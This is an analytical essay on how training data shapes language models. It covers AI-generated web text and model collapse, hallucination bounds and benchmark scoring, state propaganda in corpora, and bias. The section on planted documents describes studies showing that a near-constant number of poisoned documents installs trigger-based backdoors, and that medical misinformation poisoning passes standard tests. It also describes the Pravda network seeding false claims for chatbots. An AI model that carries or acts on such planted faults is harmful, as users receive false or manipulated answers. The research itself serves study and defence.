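Chatbots have made such text far more common. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between 2019 and August 2026 and ran them through software that detects AI writing. The software can miss AI text or flag human text by mistake, so the team used pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, to estimate how often it wrongly flagged a page. After correction, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing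 by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies that it was about 11% then, roughly when the web pages in Olmo 3's corpus end.

The 24% covers both old and new pages. Older pages contain very little AI text, so the share among new pages is almost certainly higher. Visokay and colleagues cite counts by the company Graphite in which the AI share of new English-language articles rose sharply, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. But much of the recent growth has been in other kinds of pages. Among the least connected domains, which include many small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% among the most connected. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

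A crawler that favours well-connected sites collects less AI text, but it also misses more of the small sites where ordinary people write. A page that AI has edited can still be accurate and informative. If a hairdresser asks a chatbot to tidy up a price list, the prices still come from the hairdresser, though the chatbot may have changed the wording.

Developers also generate training text on purpose. Orr notes that OpenAI's disclosure under California law lists synthetic data among its sources, and other models generated many of the example answers used in Olmo 3's post-training.

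In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues tested the extreme case. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

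When a language model is trained on another model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in 10,000, and a model generates 10,000 sentences to train its successor. Even if the model's probabilities match the original frequencies exactly, the chance that the phrase never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on those sentences will hardly ever produce it, and the loss tends to be permanent.

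The main reply is that developers don't train models this way, because human text remains available as models produce more. Shumailov and colleagues themselves saw only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each generation's training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it, and the models stopped getting steadily worse. Developers can do the same, since Common Crawl's archive holds many years of pages from before chatbots.

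That is a good answer to the fear that models will decay into gibberish, but it is less reassuring for small groups, because these experiments mostly measured average performance. If each generation includes only 1,000 human sentences chosen at random, the rare phrase has less than a 10% chance of being among them. If developers keep all the human text, the phrase survives, but its share shrinks as machine-written text accumulates.

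## Why models state falsehoods: errors, gaps and outdated facts in the data

Accurate training data does not guarantee an accurate model, or vice versa. A model can fail to retain rare facts as easily as rare phrases, and may produce something false in their place even if every page in the corpus is true. It can also learn from many mistaken pages and still give the right answer.

Suppose 60% of the pages that date a battle give the correct date, and the other 40% contain typing errors that produce forty different wrong dates, each on 1% of the pages. A model that always picked the most probable date would always be right. But chatbots usually pick partly at random, and one that reproduced these proportions exactly would be wrong 40% of the time.

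A model is more likely to state a falsehood if the mistaken pages in its training data repeat the same error, if hardly any pages state the truth, or if the facts have changed since the developer collected the text.

### Mistakes that many pages share

Suppose 70% of the pages on some subject repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. If the model gives the myth a probability of q and the truth 1 − q, the average error that pretraining works to reduce is

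−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average error is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that favoured the truth, with q at 0.3, would have an average error of about 0.95, so further pretraining would push it back towards the myth.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) lists false training text among the main causes of hallucination that other researchers have proposed. Lin, Hilton and Evans named the resulting false statements "imitative falsehoods", and their 2022 test, TruthfulQA, measures how often models repeat human misconceptions.

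Developers can reduce part of this problem after pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That makes sense, because people know which myths are common and can write example answers that correct them. Obscure falsehoods are harder to correct this way because nobody keeps a list of them. An example is a false statement about a small town that a dozen websites repeat, whether by accident or because someone planted it.

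### Facts that hardly appear

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Anyone who has learned the rules of arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. A stranger's birthday does not follow from any rule, so a model can learn it only from text that states it.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, and it starts from an old statistical result. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a corpus holds N birthday statements, drawn at random from some larger source, and a random statement from that source has probability p<sub>i</sub> of being about person i. On average, the share of the corpus taken up by people who appear exactly once is

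Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>N−1</sup>

The average probability that the next statement from the source will be about somebody new is

Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>N</sup>

If 20% of the birthday statements in a large corpus are about people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of further statements would be about people who do not appear in it at all. The first percentage is called the singleton rate, and on average it differs from the second by at most 1/N, where N is the number of birthday statements in the corpus. A model could memorise a birthday that it saw once, but its unavoidable errors concern birthdays that it never saw. The singleton rate estimates how common those are.

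The second ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. A calibrated model produces statements about unfamiliar people's birthdays roughly as often as its source does, but it has no information about those dates, so nearly all of the statements are false.

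In its simplest form, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − ε,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e<sup>−s</sup>/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε)/n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- MF is the singleton rate, meaning the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n.
- n is the number of training documents.
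- Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. To calculate it, one groups together statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, replaces the true frequency of each statement with its group's average, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and these averages.
- s measures how rare the truth is. False statements outnumber true ones by at least e<sup>s</sup> to 1.
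- ε is the accepted risk that the inequality fails. (Kalai and Vempala write δ, which has another meaning in the next formula.)

The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data is entirely true, and that the model generates text without a question to answer. It also assumes that, after training, all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true and equally likely, on average, to appear in further text.

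Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the probability that the model gives a false answer to a question drawn from the same mix as the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E<sub>c</sub> is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E<sub>c</sub>| is the size of the smallest such set. For birthdays it is 364, ignoring leap years.

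The last term, δ, is a simpler measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between two shares, the share of the model's output and the share of the training data made up of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E<sub>c</sub>|. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if δ were large, scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down would reduce the average error, and training would make that change.

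For an example with numbers, let a corpus contain 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. If the model is perfectly calibrated, then

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

At least 18% of its answers would be false. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can do about this well, because some training method achieves

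err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E<sub>c</sub>| + 1) + 13/√N

In the example, that is about 20.1%. The method memorises every birthday in the data and picks a random date for everybody else.

The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the corpus. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term rises to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. With 100,000 statements, the third term is larger than the singleton rate, so the formula gives no guaranteed minimum.

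Cleaning the data would not help, because the example already assumes that every statement in it is true. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that nothing in the training data depends on the birthdays missing from it. Those birthdays could just as well be drawn at random after training, so no training method could predict them better than chance. Errors in the data would probably raise the rate further.

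The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times. Country capitals have a singleton rate of about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But even a corpus drawn from the whole web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point to the minutes of public meetings, which are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate pages, so fewer facts appear more than once.

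### Experiments and refinements

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on data they could control. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records of films with their actors, directors, genres and years. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models hallucinated less often than one would expect from the singleton rate alone, which is compatible with the theorem because their miscalibration rose too.

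They then trained four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Hallucination again rose with the singleton rate. They also tried repeating some biographies so that the model would become overconfident about those and generate fewer doubtful statements. For the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%.

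Miao and Kearns emphasise this figure, but the GPT-2 results are more relevant to chatbots, most of which share GPT-2's basic design. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. A model trained on some facts ten times may also keep repeating them in its output. The experiments are good evidence that how often facts appear in the training data affects hallucination, but much weaker evidence that developers can fix the problem by repeating a few documents.

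One might hope that a big enough corpus would eventually contain every fact that matters. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that size alone is not enough within the same mathematical framework. They look at how often a model produces statements that are absent from its training data. If U is the set of absent statements, g(U) is the probability that the model produces one of them, and K is the largest possible number of true statements, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

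g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

If there are at most a million true statements and a trillion absent ones, and ε is 1%, the bracketed term is 0.9999, so practically everything new that the model produces is false. The formula doesn't include calibration or the size of the corpus. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination only by never producing anything new.

That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that all absent statements are equally likely to be true. Real models do better than this, since some absent statements can be inferred from the data. For example, a shop that opened in 1990 and closed ten years later must have closed in 2000. The supporting experiment is also weak. Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each new output could be a review. This tests whether the outputs are plausible, not whether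 they are true.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They suppose that some absent statements form a frontier of reasonable conjectures, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among the frontier statements a model generates, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every conjecture has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces on average one discovery for each falsehood.

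In models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, a higher singleton rate consistently led to more correct discoveries. A developer who removed rare facts to make a model safer might therefore make it less useful for science. A chemist can test a proposed formula before anyone relies on it, but a false claim about a named person, such as the councillor in the first invented case, may do harm as soon as someone reads it.

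### Causes outside the data

The theorems apply to a calibrated model that admits ignorance no more often than its training text does, but developers can build systems that don't meet those conditions. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, written for general readers, likewise says that models "can abstain when uncertain".

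Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining problem on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

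Accuracy scores can mislead because they don't distinguish false answers from declined questions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly. But o4-mini gave false answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions.

The proposed remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer and to state the penalty in the question. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models in February 2026. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have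 done better by declining every question.

This shows that the models answered too readily and that ordinary tests would not discourage it, but not how much of the habit came from the tests, since nobody trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and attributing the problem to industry-wide tests is fairly convenient for a developer. Developers choose which scores to pursue, and OpenAI could have preferred models that decline to answer more often, whatever the public rankings rewarded.

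Some errors have little to do with missing facts or scoring. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The model processes text as tokens, which are chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as individual letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the answer right by spelling the word out first. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference in their answers came from how the models work.

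Invented references are harder to explain. Books and articles usually appear in several places online, so their singleton rate should be low, yet early chatbots were notorious for making them up. One court fined lawyers $5,000 over legal research that cited non-existent cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else, even though the titles were in its training data. They note that letting the model consult a database could help, even if the database contained nothing beyond that data.

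### Facts that have changed

The theorems also assume that facts do not change, but a model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A statement can be true when its author publishes it and when the developer collects it, but false by the time the chatbot repeats it. An auditor who checked the corpus against the facts on the day of collection would find no error in that statement.

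A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data contains the correct one, if the fact changed shortly before the cutoff. Suppose a town's mayor served for fifteen years and lost an election a month before the developer collected the data. A thousand pages name the old mayor and ten name the new one. If the model follows these proportions, it gives the new mayor a probability of about 1%. Dates on the pages may help the model identify the current mayor, but the imbalance makes this harder.

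Frequent repetition in the training data protects against errors caused by a fact's rarity, but it makes errors worse when the fact is outdated. Miao and Kearns's remedy could have the same effect if the repeated documents were out of date. The most direct solution is to let the chatbot search for current pages.

### How often recent models are wrong

The February 2026 tests give a rough idea of how often leading models state falsehoods. The table shows percentages of SimpleQA questions, calculated from the published scores, so rounding may shift them by about a point. In the version with a consistency check, the model answered each question twice and declined to reply if its answers disagreed.

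| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

One of the questions is which years the Mexican general Santa Anna served as vice president. People mostly ask chatbots about much more familiar things, so these rates overstate the errors in everyday use. They may better reflect how often chatbots get questions about obscure people wrong.

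The consistency check removed between a third and two-thirds of the false answers, but also removed some correct ones. It works because invented details tend to vary from one attempt to the next. It should be much less effective against popular myths and outdated facts, which a model is likely to repeat every time.

Newer models do better on *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both factual recall and whether a model recognises the gaps in its knowledge. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it that November, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. On the current version, Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers up to 79% of the questions correctly. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

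The next lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model so small that it can't have stored many of the answers and must usually decline to answer. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate without having learned much. The result also supports Kalai and colleagues' view that gaps in the data don't make false statements unavoidable, since a model with large gaps in its knowledge can avoid filling them with falsehoods.

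None of these figures measures how a chatbot performs when it searches the web first. Several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that searching reduces hallucination, but it doesn't eliminate it, because a model that has learned to guess may still guess if the search finds nothing useful. Models also sometimes add details that are not in the document they were given. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this must happen, since software could compare the answer with the document and reject anything unsupported.

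### The false conviction

The theorem explains less of the councillor's case than it seems to, even though the case looks like a typical error about a rare fact. If the question is whether a court convicted the councillor, there is only one wrong answer, so the correction term 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| is 2. That is more than any singleton rate, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. The theorem predicts that a model will get obscure councillors' birthdays wrong, but it does not predict that the model will accuse them of crimes.

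Very few councillors are criminals, but a model learns how often pages mention convictions, and local politicians may get most of their coverage when something goes wrong. Suppose one councillor in 1,000 has a conviction, but one in 20 web pages about a named councillor reports one. A model that followed the pages would produce the accusation fifty times more often than one that had learned the true rate. This could happen even if every page were true, because people write about some events more than others.

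If the company searched its training text for the councillor's name, it might find a page that made the false claim, which the model could have copied. It might instead find an accurate report about somebody with a similar name, or only the minutes of a council meeting. In those two cases, the training text would not contain the false claim, so deleting errors from it would not have stopped the model from making the claim. The company would then have to explain why its model answered at all with so little information about the councillor, which depends on how the company trained and tested the model.

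## Deliberate attempts to shape the training data

If the company found a page accusing the councillor, it would want to know who wrote it and why. A political rival might have published it for local voters, and a crawler collecting training data might have copied it along with billions of others. The rival would then have changed what the chatbot says without touching the model, and perhaps without having heard of it. The page could also affect an answer through retrieval, if the chatbot searched for the councillor's name. Retrieval can pick up a new page within hours, but the page stops affecting answers once it drops out of the search results. A page used in training takes months to affect answers, but can go on affecting them for as long as the model is in use.

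Governments write ordinary propaganda for people, and models pick it up by accident. Other publishers seem to write mainly for models, hoping that crawlers and search engines will collect their pages, which critics call "LLM grooming". Data poisoning, in the narrow sense, means planting documents to cause a particular fault. Training makes no distinction between these aims, and a page rarely reveals its author's. (A corpus can also lean politically without anyone planning it, as Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025).)

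### State media in the corpus

The best-documented case is Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for wording that matched two sets of articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The sets were 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

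They compared documents by their sequences of five consecutive words. If one document has n such sequences, another has m, they share k, and no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their similarity is

k / √(nm)

The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, so two articles with 500 sequences each had to share at least 100. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese collection and 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

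Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording had apparently spread by copying, so a search for state media by web address would miss most of these documents.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified state media pages by their web addresses. It took its list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control the media they own or fund, and extracted their pages from two open corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The result was 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or about 58 million without duplicates. The outlets' own sites supplied just 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The other study used a different corpus and definition, but its figures also give about 0.2% (12% of 1.64%). A developer that blocked only the official addresses would probably miss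 most of the state's wording.

State media make up a much larger share of the pages in some small languages because so little other text exists. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl. Governments control the editorial line of the outlets that published 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, so these outlets supply roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the corpus.

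Li and colleagues count any government's outlets as state media, including editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, so the figure doesn't mean that Beijing wrote a tenth of the text. Their controlled group includes the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, which State Media Monitor reclassified in 2025. A high share can also come entirely from independent outlets, as it does in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, where state media supply 7.7% of the pages.

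In English the total is small, but its make-up has changed. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use the 2025 ratings for every year, but the 2022 ratings give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the jump since late 2024 to publishers, most of them independent, that barred crawlers from their sites. Publishers have good reasons to keep their work from companies that don't pay for it, but when they do, more of what remains comes from outlets that want to be read as widely as possible, including by crawlers.

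### The effect on answers

Finding text in an open corpus does not prove that commercial models learned from it. To test whether they had, Waight and colleagues gave several commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web. A model might complete a phrase it has never seen if the wording is predictable, but the team estimated that the state media phrases were less predictable than the web phrases.

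They also tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents, using scripted news for one version, other state-controlled news on the same subjects for a second, and random web pages for a third. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random pages answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

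This is strong evidence that training text can change a model's political answers, but the size of the effect may be different in commercial models. Llama 2 had learned from relatively little Chinese, so a few thousand articles at the end of its training probably affected it more than they would have affected a model trained on more Chinese.

To test commercial models, the team compared their answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers about China, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The team then looked at 37 other countries,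 each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without any prompting from the state. The Llama experiment only partly addresses this alternative explanation. Scripted news had the largest effect, but the random web pages also made the answers somewhat more favourable. The state influences those pages too, because censors remove criticism before a crawler can find it. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control best explains all of them together. They make a convincing case that state control affects models' answers, but can't say how much of the gap between languages it causes.

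The commercial models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the main tests on newer models. All still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and they completed far more of the state media phrases.

A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its answers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked four models about ten disputed accounts of Russia's war in Ukraine. The models shared a common base but had further training for different language communities. The study found that the corpus, the languages it covered and the format of the question affected the answers more than the model's supposed cultural origin did.

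Readers of a state newspaper can usually find out who publishes it, but Waight and colleagues describe a language model as laundering the state's words into seemingly objective text. They think this influence has so far been unintentional. However, governments now have a reason to try it deliberately.

### Filtering out propaganda

A developer that wants to remove such influence has to decide which influence is objectionable. Waight and colleagues found signs that the same mechanism operates with official vaccination schedules, and few people would want a developer to filter those out.

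The filtering of Russian text for TildeOpen, the model for 34 European languages, shows how difficult the decision is. Bergmanis and colleagues blocked websites that EU law bans, including the Pravda network's, which they describe as a legal obligation. But they chose to delete Russian documents on subjects such as war and LGBT issues, which as far as they know no developer had done before. They justify this by pointing to Russian law, under which public opposition to the war can bring up to 15 years in prison and restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" suppress dissent. They conclude that Russian text on these topics reflects what the state permits rather than what Russians would otherwise write.

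This argument is serious and resembles the point about Chinese censorship. But a filter by subject would have deleted an exile's anti-war article along with a defence ministry press release. The team acknowledges that it may have lost forum discussions and other evidence of Russian society and culture.

Bergmanis and colleagues also justify the special treatment of Russian by saying that the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express a range of views. But TildeOpen also covers Hungarian, Serbian and Turkish. In the data that Li and colleagues collected, the Hungarian and Serbian state media are entirely government-controlled, and Turkey's non-English state media are almost entirely so. This weakens the case for singling out Russian, though it does not put those governments on a level with Russia's.

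Bergmanis and colleagues had not tested the model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests existed for most of its languages, so nobody knows whether the filter worked. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They published what they removed and why, so a Russian speaker who disagrees can object to specific choices. A developer that applied the same filter in secret would make the same political decision without having to defend it.

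### Planted documents

Propaganda seems to need a large volume of text because it competes with everything else in the corpus on the same subject, but a planted fault may need very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors, which are hidden faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and roughly the same small number of planted documents was enough to create a backdoor at every size. Because the largest corpus was more than forty times the size of the smallest, the share of planted text needed fell by a similar factor.

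Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to corrupt. The new result considerably weakens that assumption, though the experiments used models much smaller than today's largest. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is about 23 times as large as the biggest one that Souly and colleagues used. A backdoor is also especially easy to plant, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger and so doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. The result does not imply that the same few documents could teach a model that Paris is in Spain.

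False claims can affect a model more easily when they concern a narrow subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a corpus's tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical tests. Even that small a fraction of a corpus can be a large share of its text about one treatment.

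An auditor who relied on those standard tests would have passed the corrupted models. But in the same study, checking outputs against a structured database of medical knowledge caught about 92% of the harmful content. That check didn't require knowing who had planted what, so a well-designed test of outputs can sometimes make up for not knowing what is in the training data.

### The Pravda network

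The longest argument about writing for models concerns a group of pro-Kremlin websites known as the Pravda network. According to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), the network has published more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The sites only republish posts from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels.

Hardly anyone seems to read the network's sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited figures of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

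A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. The audit also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives.

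*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) disputes this. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two locations, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. All 34 were replies to questions about obscure claims, not widely debunked ones. The researchers conclude that the main cause is data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so that a chatbot searching the web finds little besides the Pravda sites. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation alongside those that endorsed it.

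The criticism of the 33% figure is fair, but the contrast between grooming and data voids is too sharp. The researchers expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions. But a network that publishes millions of articles would be most likely to succeed where nobody else has written anything, and the researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. A void may therefore explain why a chatbot repeats a false claim, but not who published it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise attributes some chatbot errors to accidental exposure and others to deliberate seeding.

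Later audits fit this reading. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked two models only about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets ignored. Both repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported the results in the Ukrainian press.

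| Audit | Chatbots or models | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | False stories that the Pravda network spread | 33% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 4 | 13 claims, ten of them obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | 5 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
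| GDI | 2 | Claims that mainstream outlets ignored | 70–71% repeated the claim, and 20–34% presented it as true |

These percentages do not show a trend, because the audits used different questions and counted different things as failures. A person who asks an everyday question about the war is much less likely to get a false answer than a reader might infer from the GDI figures.

The audits are also weak evidence about training data. Many of the chatbots searched the web while answering, so a citation to a Pravda site shows what the search found rather than what the model had learned. GDI tested one remedy for the search problem by excluding 191 sites from Claude's results. The sites almost disappeared from its sources, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34, too few to show a difference). Other sites may well have carried the same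 claims, just as Chinese state wording appears on many non-government sites.

### Answering for a stranger's text

Whoever planted a page may be anonymous or in a country that won't cooperate, and then no forum can question them. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda network, and TigerWeb's founder, but CheckFirst found that the network kept publishing. People who want an explanation will therefore turn to the model's developer, which can truthfully say that it didn't write the text.

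The strength of that defence depends on what the developer could have known. University researchers used public lists and text matching to find state media in open corpora, and a developer could do the same with its own data. The Pravda network is also well documented. A developer that trains on either has done so by choice or by neglect. It has a stronger defence when a few documents have been planted among billions, because no search will reliably find them unless someone knows what to look for. A court or regulator could still fairly ask what precautions the developer took, such as how it chose its sources, whether it tested for this kind of fault, and how quickly it acted after a complaint.

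It would be easy to plant false claims about the councillor. So few pages mention the name that a handful of false ones could outnumber the rest, and someone could publish them without technical skill or a foreign government's help. If the company had recorded each page's address and collection date, it could tell the councillor which website to pursue. Those records would not prove that the pages caused the answer, but they would give the company's account some support that others could check. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell a planted accusation from one the model had made up, and any developer could blame a falsehood on an attacker nobody can find.

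## How bias passes from data to model

A model can treat people unfairly even if nobody has planted a document or written anything false. In the invented hiring case, two applicants made the same points, but the one who wrote in a minority dialect scored six instead of eight. The penalty may come from what the training data contains about people who write that way. The dialect may also be rare in the data, but rarity alone seems more likely to make scores erratic than consistently low.

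### Skew and social bias

A skew is a difference between the proportions in the data and those in a stated reference population. If women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 30% of the sentences about it, the text is skewed by ten percentage points relative to the workforce. A social bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how a model treats or describes groups. Counting can show that the difference exists, but people have to judge whether it is unfair.

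Skew in a corpus and bias in a model can each occur without the other. A corpus with far too many pages about chess players has a skew that harms nobody. A corpus that mentioned male midwives in proportion to their share of the profession would have no skew, but a model that learned from it to mark down men applying for midwifery jobs would be biased.

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans or medical care unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman causes representational harm.

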